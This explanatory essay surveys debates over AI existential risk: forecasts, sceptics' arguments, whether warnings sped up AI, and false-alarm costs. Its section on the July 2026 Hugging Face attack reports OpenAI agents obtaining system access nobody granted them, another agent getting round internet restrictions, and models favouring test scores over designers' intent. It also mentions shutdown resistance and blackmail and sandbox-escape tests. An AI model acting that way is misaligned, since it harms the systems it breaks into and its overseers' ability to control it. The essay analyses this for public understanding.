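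More researchers do not remove every delay, however. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR found the company's models improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right if 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for training runs to finish, took as long as ever. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

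### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is directly relevant to the argument about control. Mother Jones cites it as a prominent example of a wider tendency for models to prioritize good test scores over what their designers want.

Bengio had described how this could happen. A developer gives a system a goal and an approximate set of safety rules. If the system can't easily achieve the goal within the rules, it may look for a way to follow their letter but not their purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes.

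The attack therefore supports part of the mechanism behind the warnings. The agents obtained access to Hugging Face's systems that nobody had decided to give them, and hundreds of them worked together. Slow adoption by customers offered no protection, because the agents were still in a test. OpenAI was also slow to understand what had happened. Its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

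But the attack does not show that the agents wanted to survive, to hurt people or to hold power for its own sake. A break-in is also far from a permanent loss of human control, which would require AI systems to keep running and obtaining electricity, chips and money while people tried hard to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain these agents once it knew about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the attack as a security failure that better isolation and monitoring would prevent. Someone more worried could answer that it happened at one of the companies best equipped to prevent it. Later incidents should help show who is right. If break-outs become rarer as models improve, because companies have learned to contain them, the argument for human control will look much stronger. The early evidence is unfavourable, because another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September,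 when the company had strong reason to be careful.

### The limits of language models

Yann LeCun's technical case against large language models starts from the way they write, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. LeCun also thinks a machine that learns mainly from text will plan badly in the physical world, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and handling things.

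The formula assumes that a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the real problem. If it does, a model can evidently produce a very long piece of reasoning without its errors accumulating as the formula predicts.

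Gary Marcus's main doubt is that language models generalise poorly beyond cases that resemble their training data. He thinks this explains why they state falsehoods confidently and fail at tasks that look easy. He and LeCun were describing real weaknesses, but some of the claims they drew from them have not lasted:

- In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.
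- In March 2022 Marcus published an essay entitled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Mother Jones now describes frontier models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics.
- Two months later Marcus listed five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029. One was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify. A model that can write a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has probably come most of the way. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the proof is no evidence about that.

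Doubts about AI's reliability have held up better than predictions about particular skills. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can reject faulty proofs as many times as necessary, but much ordinary work has no such check.

Sceptics also say that language models "just predict the next word" or lack true intelligence. Bengio considers this a distraction because, in his view, the danger depends on a system's goals and what it can achieve, whether or not it thinks as people do.

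LeCun expects AI to reach human level through a kind of system other than language models, so his doubts about language models mainly concern timing. He separately argues that people's desire to dominate comes from evolution and that engineers need not build it into machines. Bengio replies that a system may resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving its goal, or because somebody deliberately gave it the goal of preserving itself. He adds that nobody has a method that would reliably prevent this in a machine more capable than its makers.

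### The forecast of November 2026

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and later wipes out humanity. Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter, and admitted that the method behind their original model had "huge weaknesses".

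Less than three months later, the group's forecast returned to 2027. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

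METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. When they extended the new trends in several ways, they got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

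The forecast therefore depends heavily on a measurement that METR itself calls very uncertain. METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on real work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger.

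Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research. But he also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI published richer data about itself the same month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones.

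The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmarks themselves. He compares the length of task that AI should manage according to its test results with the length it manages in real work inside AI companies. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the figure upwards to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests. The test results implied roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. At Google, models managed tasks of about nine minutes, while the test results implied roughly six hours, 41 times as long.

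Naam concedes that exponential growth would quickly close even a hundredfold gap, since seven doublings multiply a number by 128. But between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could manage grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. His figures do not directly contradict METR's, because an assistant that often fails when left alone for an hour can still save a researcher a great deal of time. His figures do, however, make it harder to believe that AI will replace the researcher within a year.

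Some people who are very worried about AI also think the group went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He still thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence that year.

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a group that moved its dates back by several years and then forward again within twelve months cannot offer much certainty about either date. The forecast can at least be tested. If AI companies have not slowed down and still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the timing, though they could still be right about the mechanism.

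### Who is any good at forecasting AI?

In a Prospect essay, the science writer Philip Ball objects to treating AI's builders as the people who know best. He writes that the field has always had an odd view of the mind. Its founders considered chess a good test of human-like intelligence, and some expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades. He also complains that companies define "artificial general intelligence" as a collection of tasks they can measure and sell, which leaves out much of human intelligence.

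People who build AI have made bad predictions about it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton understood the technology well, but not what radiologists do all day or how hospitals change. Predicting human extinction also requires knowledge of politics, security and biology that people who build AI may not have.

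But builders have also underestimated AI. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, expected such abilities to be decades away. The useful comparison is therefore between builders' forecasts and other people's.

The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison between June and October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. Their median estimates differed widely:

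| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Humanity dies out from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the rows about AI specialised in AI, and those in the last row came from all the fields. The AI experts considered extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer. Hubinger's estimate is more than three times the AI experts' 3% and covers ten years, whereas theirs covered most of a century.

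Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models did better than either group had expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

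This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less when they say dangerous AI is a long way off. It is a weaker reason to reject their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can underestimate a machine's test scores and still be right that people would keep it under control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

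### Numbers that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024), they consider three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past house fires, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more reliable than it is. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because it takes hundreds of similar events to find out whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

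Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of the danger. He compares experts' estimates to economists' long-range predictions, which are worth some attention but not enough to base policy on. His own case relies more on reasons to think a very capable system could acquire dangerous goals.

He also answers people who compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss dictates what a person should do. He replies that the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is not tiny. But this reply relies on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If the real chance could just as well be one in a million, the comparison is fair.

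A reliable estimate of the risk matters much more for some policies than for others. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. If a testing law that cost a few billion dollars removed even a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth having at either figure. A ban on advanced AI for several decades could delay medical treatments that would save millions of lives, so it might be a terrible policy at 0.1% and an excellent one at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that nobody knows whether the testing law would reduce the risk at all.

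### Earlier predictions of doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* says that people have been predicting the end of civilisation through technology for about a century. After the First World War, writers and politicians across the West feared that the next generation of weapons would destroy it. Others later expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming to do so. Civilisation has survived, which suggests that people are prone to such fears whether or not they have good grounds. Palladium adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be assessed separately.

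A handful of failed predictions is only limited evidence against the next one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases with little data, after *n* predictions have failed, the next has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of coming true. After the five in Palladium's history, that chance is one in seven, or 14%, which is higher than Hubinger's minimum. It would take about a hundred failures to lower it to 1%. The calculation also treats all the predictions as equally plausible and counts the fears of nuclear war and global warming as failures, although both dangers remain.

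If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any history that people can consult will therefore contain only false alarms about extinction, however dangerous the past was. The record is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors, such as the collapse of civilisation, because those survivors could have written about them.

The answer also depends on which cases one compares. Bengio looks at conflicts between groups with very unequal technology, such as the European conquest of the Americas, which often ended disastrously for the weaker side. Another comparison is AI's own short history. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people widely predicted AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, which has not happened, while most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and the harm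 flattering chatbots have done to some users. That is a poor record, but it includes real dangers that forecasters missed as well as dangers they wrongly predicted.

### The wrong remedy

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone could accept their account of the danger and still think this plan would fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the organisations that remain. Better defences would be useful even if the warnings turned out to be wrong. Bengio is doubtful because some attacks heavily favour the attacker. A hostile AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, before defenders had found a cure.

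He admits that his own remedies have weak points. A treaty works only if each side can verify that the other is keeping it, and software is easy to hide. He suggests monitoring the advanced chips that companies need to train large models, since only a few firms make them. But if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with far fewer chips, this monitoring would be much less effective.

Uncertainty about timing makes it harder to choose a remedy. Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades, so governments that wait for proof may have nothing ready. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than the fastest forecasts allow, or if it fails when the danger arrives later than expected. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would be too late if superintelligence arrived in 2027, and a one-year emergency pause would have ended long before if it arrived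 in 2035.

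## Have the warnings sped up AI development?

Some critics accuse people who warn about AI of speeding up its development. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), a contributing writer counted some of them among the industry's biggest champions. The accusation could be true even of people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down.

The warnings could have sped up AI development by inspiring people to found and fund AI companies, by convincing investors that a very powerful technology was near, or by convincing governments that whoever controlled it would dominate everyone else. Each of these effects has to be compared with what would have happened without the warnings. AI would have advanced anyway, because chips were getting cheaper and businesses wanted software that could read, write and recognise images.

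### Companies that worried people founded

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Few investors took the idea seriously. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Legg shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI, and in 2011 he called it the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014.

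The purchase alarmed other people who feared superintelligence. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that someone other than Google should develop AI first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that they could attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan a month later, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman also wanted to hold back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, then publish it with a note about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Both men feared AI, but they put building it ahead of calling for limits on it.

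Musk has said that he backed OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take safety seriously enough. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his worry in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He helped recruit some of OpenAI's most important researchers, according to Fortune (2023), and Altman expected DeepMind to respond with "massive counteroffers". Musk's fear of DeepMind later became a reason to spend far more money on OpenAI. He tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as arguing that nothing else had even a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

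In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had done much to accelerate AI and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wants companies like OpenAI to stop, but the 2015 emails show that fear of AI helped start the company.

People who feared what an existing AI company would do have repeatedly started competitors. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Its early investors included the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence.

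Few other people seem to have been ready to found similar companies in Altman's place. He told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it, according to Fortune (2025). But many of the technical advances did not depend on him or on Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

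A rough calculation shows how much a determined founder could speed up AI development. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year, as chips and methods improve, and one company believes in AGI strongly enough to spend ten times as much as anyone else would. The others will be able to afford the same model a little over three years later. The gap shrinks if they also raise their budgets, and it disappears if one of them would have spent as much for ordinary commercial reasons.

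These founders may have been motivated as much by hope as by fear. Newport attributes the companies' plans to a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will "either heal the world or destroy it". People who expected only the healing would also have had a good reason to build it, so the idea of superintelligence probably had more influence than the warnings did.

### Free publicity

Gary Marcus made the best-known version of this charge in a March 2026 essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argued that people who wanted to slow AI had instead given its makers free publicity by proclaiming that large language models would soon change the world. The companies, he said, grew rich on an unkept promise to create AGI. Marcus had drafted the essay the previous summer and regretted not publishing it then.

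Marcus's argument overlaps with the one in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, which is about the companies themselves. But Marcus mainly blames people who were nominally independent of the companies and wanted the opposite result.

He doesn't measure how much money the warnings attracted, and the timing counts against his claim. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, after ChatGPT's success but before that spring's pause letter and extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues add that a warning need not advertise AI as an all-powerful machine that companies and nations must build no matter what. They cite research on how criminals or terrorists could misuse AI to make biological weapons, which gives investors little reason to buy shares.

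Ordinary competition also drove the companies. In October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model roughly as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability or someone else did (Willison, 2026, reproduces the email). He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new competitors to raise money, which are business reasons that don't depend on any belief about superintelligence.

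But ChatGPT is not a wholly separate explanation for the boom, because fear of AI had helped to create OpenAI, the company that built it. Safety research also contributed to ChatGPT. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues, hoping to make AI do what people want, published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which described a way to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used this kind of training to turn a language model that only continued texts into a helpful chatbot, which is much easier to sell. The warnings may therefore have increased investment even if no investor took them seriously.

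Worry about a race has sometimes led a company to hold back. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most.

A clearer link between a warning and money came in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027 and warned that controlling superintelligence was an unsolved problem. He then started an investment fund based on his forecast, and within about a year it managed more than $1.5 billion. He had presented the forecast and the danger together, though his investors were presumably more interested in the forecast.

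Marcus thinks the warnings attracted money because they were exaggerated. But true warnings could have done so just as well, since investors are also interested in a powerful technology that really is coming. If the warnings are true, speeding up AI is arguably worse than wasting money on a technology that will never work, because it leaves people less time to prepare for one that might escape human control.

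### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Marcus's essay builds on one that the newsletter writer Casey Mock published on 2 March 2026. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes Mock's essay at length. Mock argues that the AI safety community had told Washington for years that whoever controls AI controls the future, so it was hardly surprising that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted it. Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched McDonald's commercials all day and is then driven past a McDonald's. Mock also thinks the people giving the warnings planned for machines that misbehave and forgot about impulsive politicians. Marcus goes further and writes that governments wanted the technology so much that they took it "by force".

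The dispute concerned a contract. The military was already using Claude, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it used the model for intelligence assessments and to identify targets. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded full discretion over how the Pentagon used the model and gave the company until 5 pm on a Friday in February to agree, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

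Amodei refused. Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth applied the label, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, as Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *Let’s Be Evil*, recount. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions under different laws:

| | Federal district court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
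|---|---|---|
| Must the risk come from an adversary? | Yes | No, it can come from anyone |
| What happened to the label? | The judge struck it down | The court upheld it, two to one |
| Did the government act because of Anthropic's public statements? | Yes, in unlawful retaliation | No, because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the Californian ruling. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority in the appeal ruling found no connection between the order and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. The question remains open because Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

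Neither finding supports Mock very well. If the appeals court is right, Hegseth acted because a supplier would not accept his terms. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that officials feared people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. A defence minister might object to a supplier's veto over any important equipment, whether or not he had heard that it could cause human extinction.

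If the Californian judge is right, Anthropic's public statements mattered because the government was punishing a critic, not because they had made the technology sound irresistible. The government excluded Claude from military work, rather than seizing it, and bought from a competitor.

Anthropic's fear of AI may also have contributed to the dispute by making the company more willing to refuse, but even that is uncertain. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t bet that the Pentagon* (2026) summarises an article in which Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier read the refusal as a commercial strategy to make Anthropic look like the moral and trustworthy supplier. Mock may still be right about Hegseth's state of mind, but he has given no statement or document in which Hegseth cites the warnings.

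The government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence of what persuades officials. Trump had effectively ended federal safety-testing requirements in January 2025, despite years of warnings. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Mythos with changing the White House's attitude, because the model was so good at attacking software that officials considered it a danger to national security. They learned of its power from what it could do and didn't need a theory of extinction. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, so officials wanted to restrict the model and use it themselves.

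### The race with China

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar charge about countries. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, talk of doomsday encourages nations to compete over AI, which benefits technology companies, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. A government may well conclude that a machine able to defeat humanity could also defeat a rival army.

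The rivalry between the United States and China over AI began before the warnings reached a wide audience. China announced in July 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. In early October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT came out, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and officials gave military reasons. Marcus himself writes that both countries will have their own language models "no matter what". If so, the warnings can't have had much effect on whether the two countries compete, though they may have made the competition more urgent.

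Aschenbrenner's essay is again the best example of how the warnings could have sped up AI development. He argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China and predicted that the government would take charge of the effort. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commissioners may have reached this view without him, since by then many people in Washington were saying much the same.

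Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about China. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. The influencer campaign linked to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules, also appealed to fear of China. So some of the most prominent talk of a race comes from people who reject the warnings.

Whether a warning encourages a race depends on what it says will happen to the winner. Suppose a country values victory at *V* and a catastrophe at −*L*, and the chance that the winning machine escapes control is *p*. If the alternative is an agreement under which nobody builds it, worth zero, racing is worthwhile only if

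(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, even a country that is certain to win should prefer the agreement once *p* exceeds 10%. A government that hears only that AI will bring enormous power has a strong reason to hurry. If it also believes that nobody can control the AI, it has a reason to stop, provided it can check that its rivals have stopped too. If it expects them to build the AI anyway, it will face much of the danger whatever it does, so racing becomes attractive again.

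Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. They were right that such a bomb was possible, but the German project later turned out to be far from success. Their warning helped to start the American effort to build one, and in 1945 Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan.

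### What the warnings have slowed

The warnings also inspired safety research, which has to be weighed against any acceleration. When OpenAI began in 2015, very few researchers worked full time on keeping advanced AI under control. Many who do so now entered the field because Yudkowsky, Bostrom or their readers persuaded them it mattered. Universities and companies would have studied reliability anyway, since customers want software that works, but would probably have paid less attention to systems that deceive their developers or resist shutdown.

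Britain is a fairly direct example of the warnings influencing public policy. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, and quoted that year's extinction statement in the same speech. The warnings probably made Britain act sooner, though governments might eventually have created such institutes because of concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons alone.

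The warnings also helped pacing win support in 2026. Accidents prompted most of that year's pauses, but people who had worried for years had a proposal ready when politicians wanted one. So far the proposal has done little to slow AI development. OpenAI's two-week pause in training and Anthropic's six-week delay are short compared with the years by which DeepMind and OpenAI may have sped it up.

The warnings could have hastened AI and still left people better prepared for it. Suppose they brought dangerous AI forward from 2036 to 2032, but made researchers start work on safety in 2016 instead of 2028. The researchers would then have 16 years to prepare instead of eight. But if only the last five years of work before the danger were useful, they would have had those five years either way, and the warnings would only have made the danger arrive four years sooner. Early researchers had to reason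 about machines that did not exist, and they could test whether a model would blackmail an engineer or break out of a sandbox only once companies had built models capable of trying.

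## What does a sincere false alarm cost?

A warning can be worth acting on even if it turns out to be wrong, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns.

### When to act on a warning

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

*pL* > *C*

Suppose a river may flood a town. An evacuation costs $2 million and would avoid $100 million of harm if the flood came, so the mayor should order one whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2%. If she orders one each time the forecast is 5%, no flood will follow about 19 times out of 20. The evacuations are still worth ordering, because each costs $2 million and avoids an average of $5 million of harm.

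*L* includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If the road out of town floods first, an evacuation prevents very little, however likely the flood is. Likewise, the enormous loss from extinction does not justify a measure that would not reduce the danger.

A false alarm may also make people less willing to respond next time. If it costs the town a further *D* in lost trust, the rule becomes

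*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose a tenth of the residents ignore the next warning after a false alarm, and that warning also has a 5% chance of being right. The lost trust then costs an average of $500,000, and the mayor's threshold rises from 2% to about 2.5%. If the same people ignore the next ten warnings, the cost rises to $5 million and the threshold to 6.7%, so she should no longer evacuate on a 5% forecast.

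Marcus worries that exaggerated claims about AI today could lead to a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

### Do people stop listening?

Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and record which were right. They count about 75% as false, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force.

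Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. False alarms affected casualties about as much as how early the warnings came. The economists concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

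For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of real warnings about how they had responded, which casualty figures don't show. They estimated that when a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of people taking any protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of their sheltering instead of doing nothing were 39% lower. Nearly two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues could not explain how a rate that people misjudge would change their behaviour, and urged caution about the result. They also listed earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no such effect.

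A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no sign that false alarms discouraged people from heeding tornado warnings. It drew on four surveys with a total of 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes are common. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more willing to take shelter.

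Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. One group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 were false alarms. Another received 56, of which 38 were false. The second group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made costlier decisions, though the effect was moderate. Participants also made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

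False alarms therefore seem to reduce people's response in some settings, but not eliminate it. The effect may be different for AI warnings, because heeding one may mean years of slower development, and the warning may not include a date. People who heed a tornado warning spend half an hour in the basement and find out the same day whether it was right. Those who do give a date for an AI warning can probably limit the loss of trust by stating their probabilities clearly, as in the frost forecasts.

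### Famine and smoke

People's responses to a warning can do far more harm than a loss of trust. Overpopulation is one of the failed apocalypses on Palladium's list, and the best-known person to warn of it was the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, written with his wife, Anne, opened with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

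Ehrlich had some reason to worry. The world's population was growing faster than ever, and after two bad harvests India had depended on American grain. But famines in the 1970s, including terrible ones in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed far fewer people than he had predicted. Farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell in most of the world, usually without compulsion.

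Ehrlich's remedies were harsh. He wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond help. He also thought it should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children.

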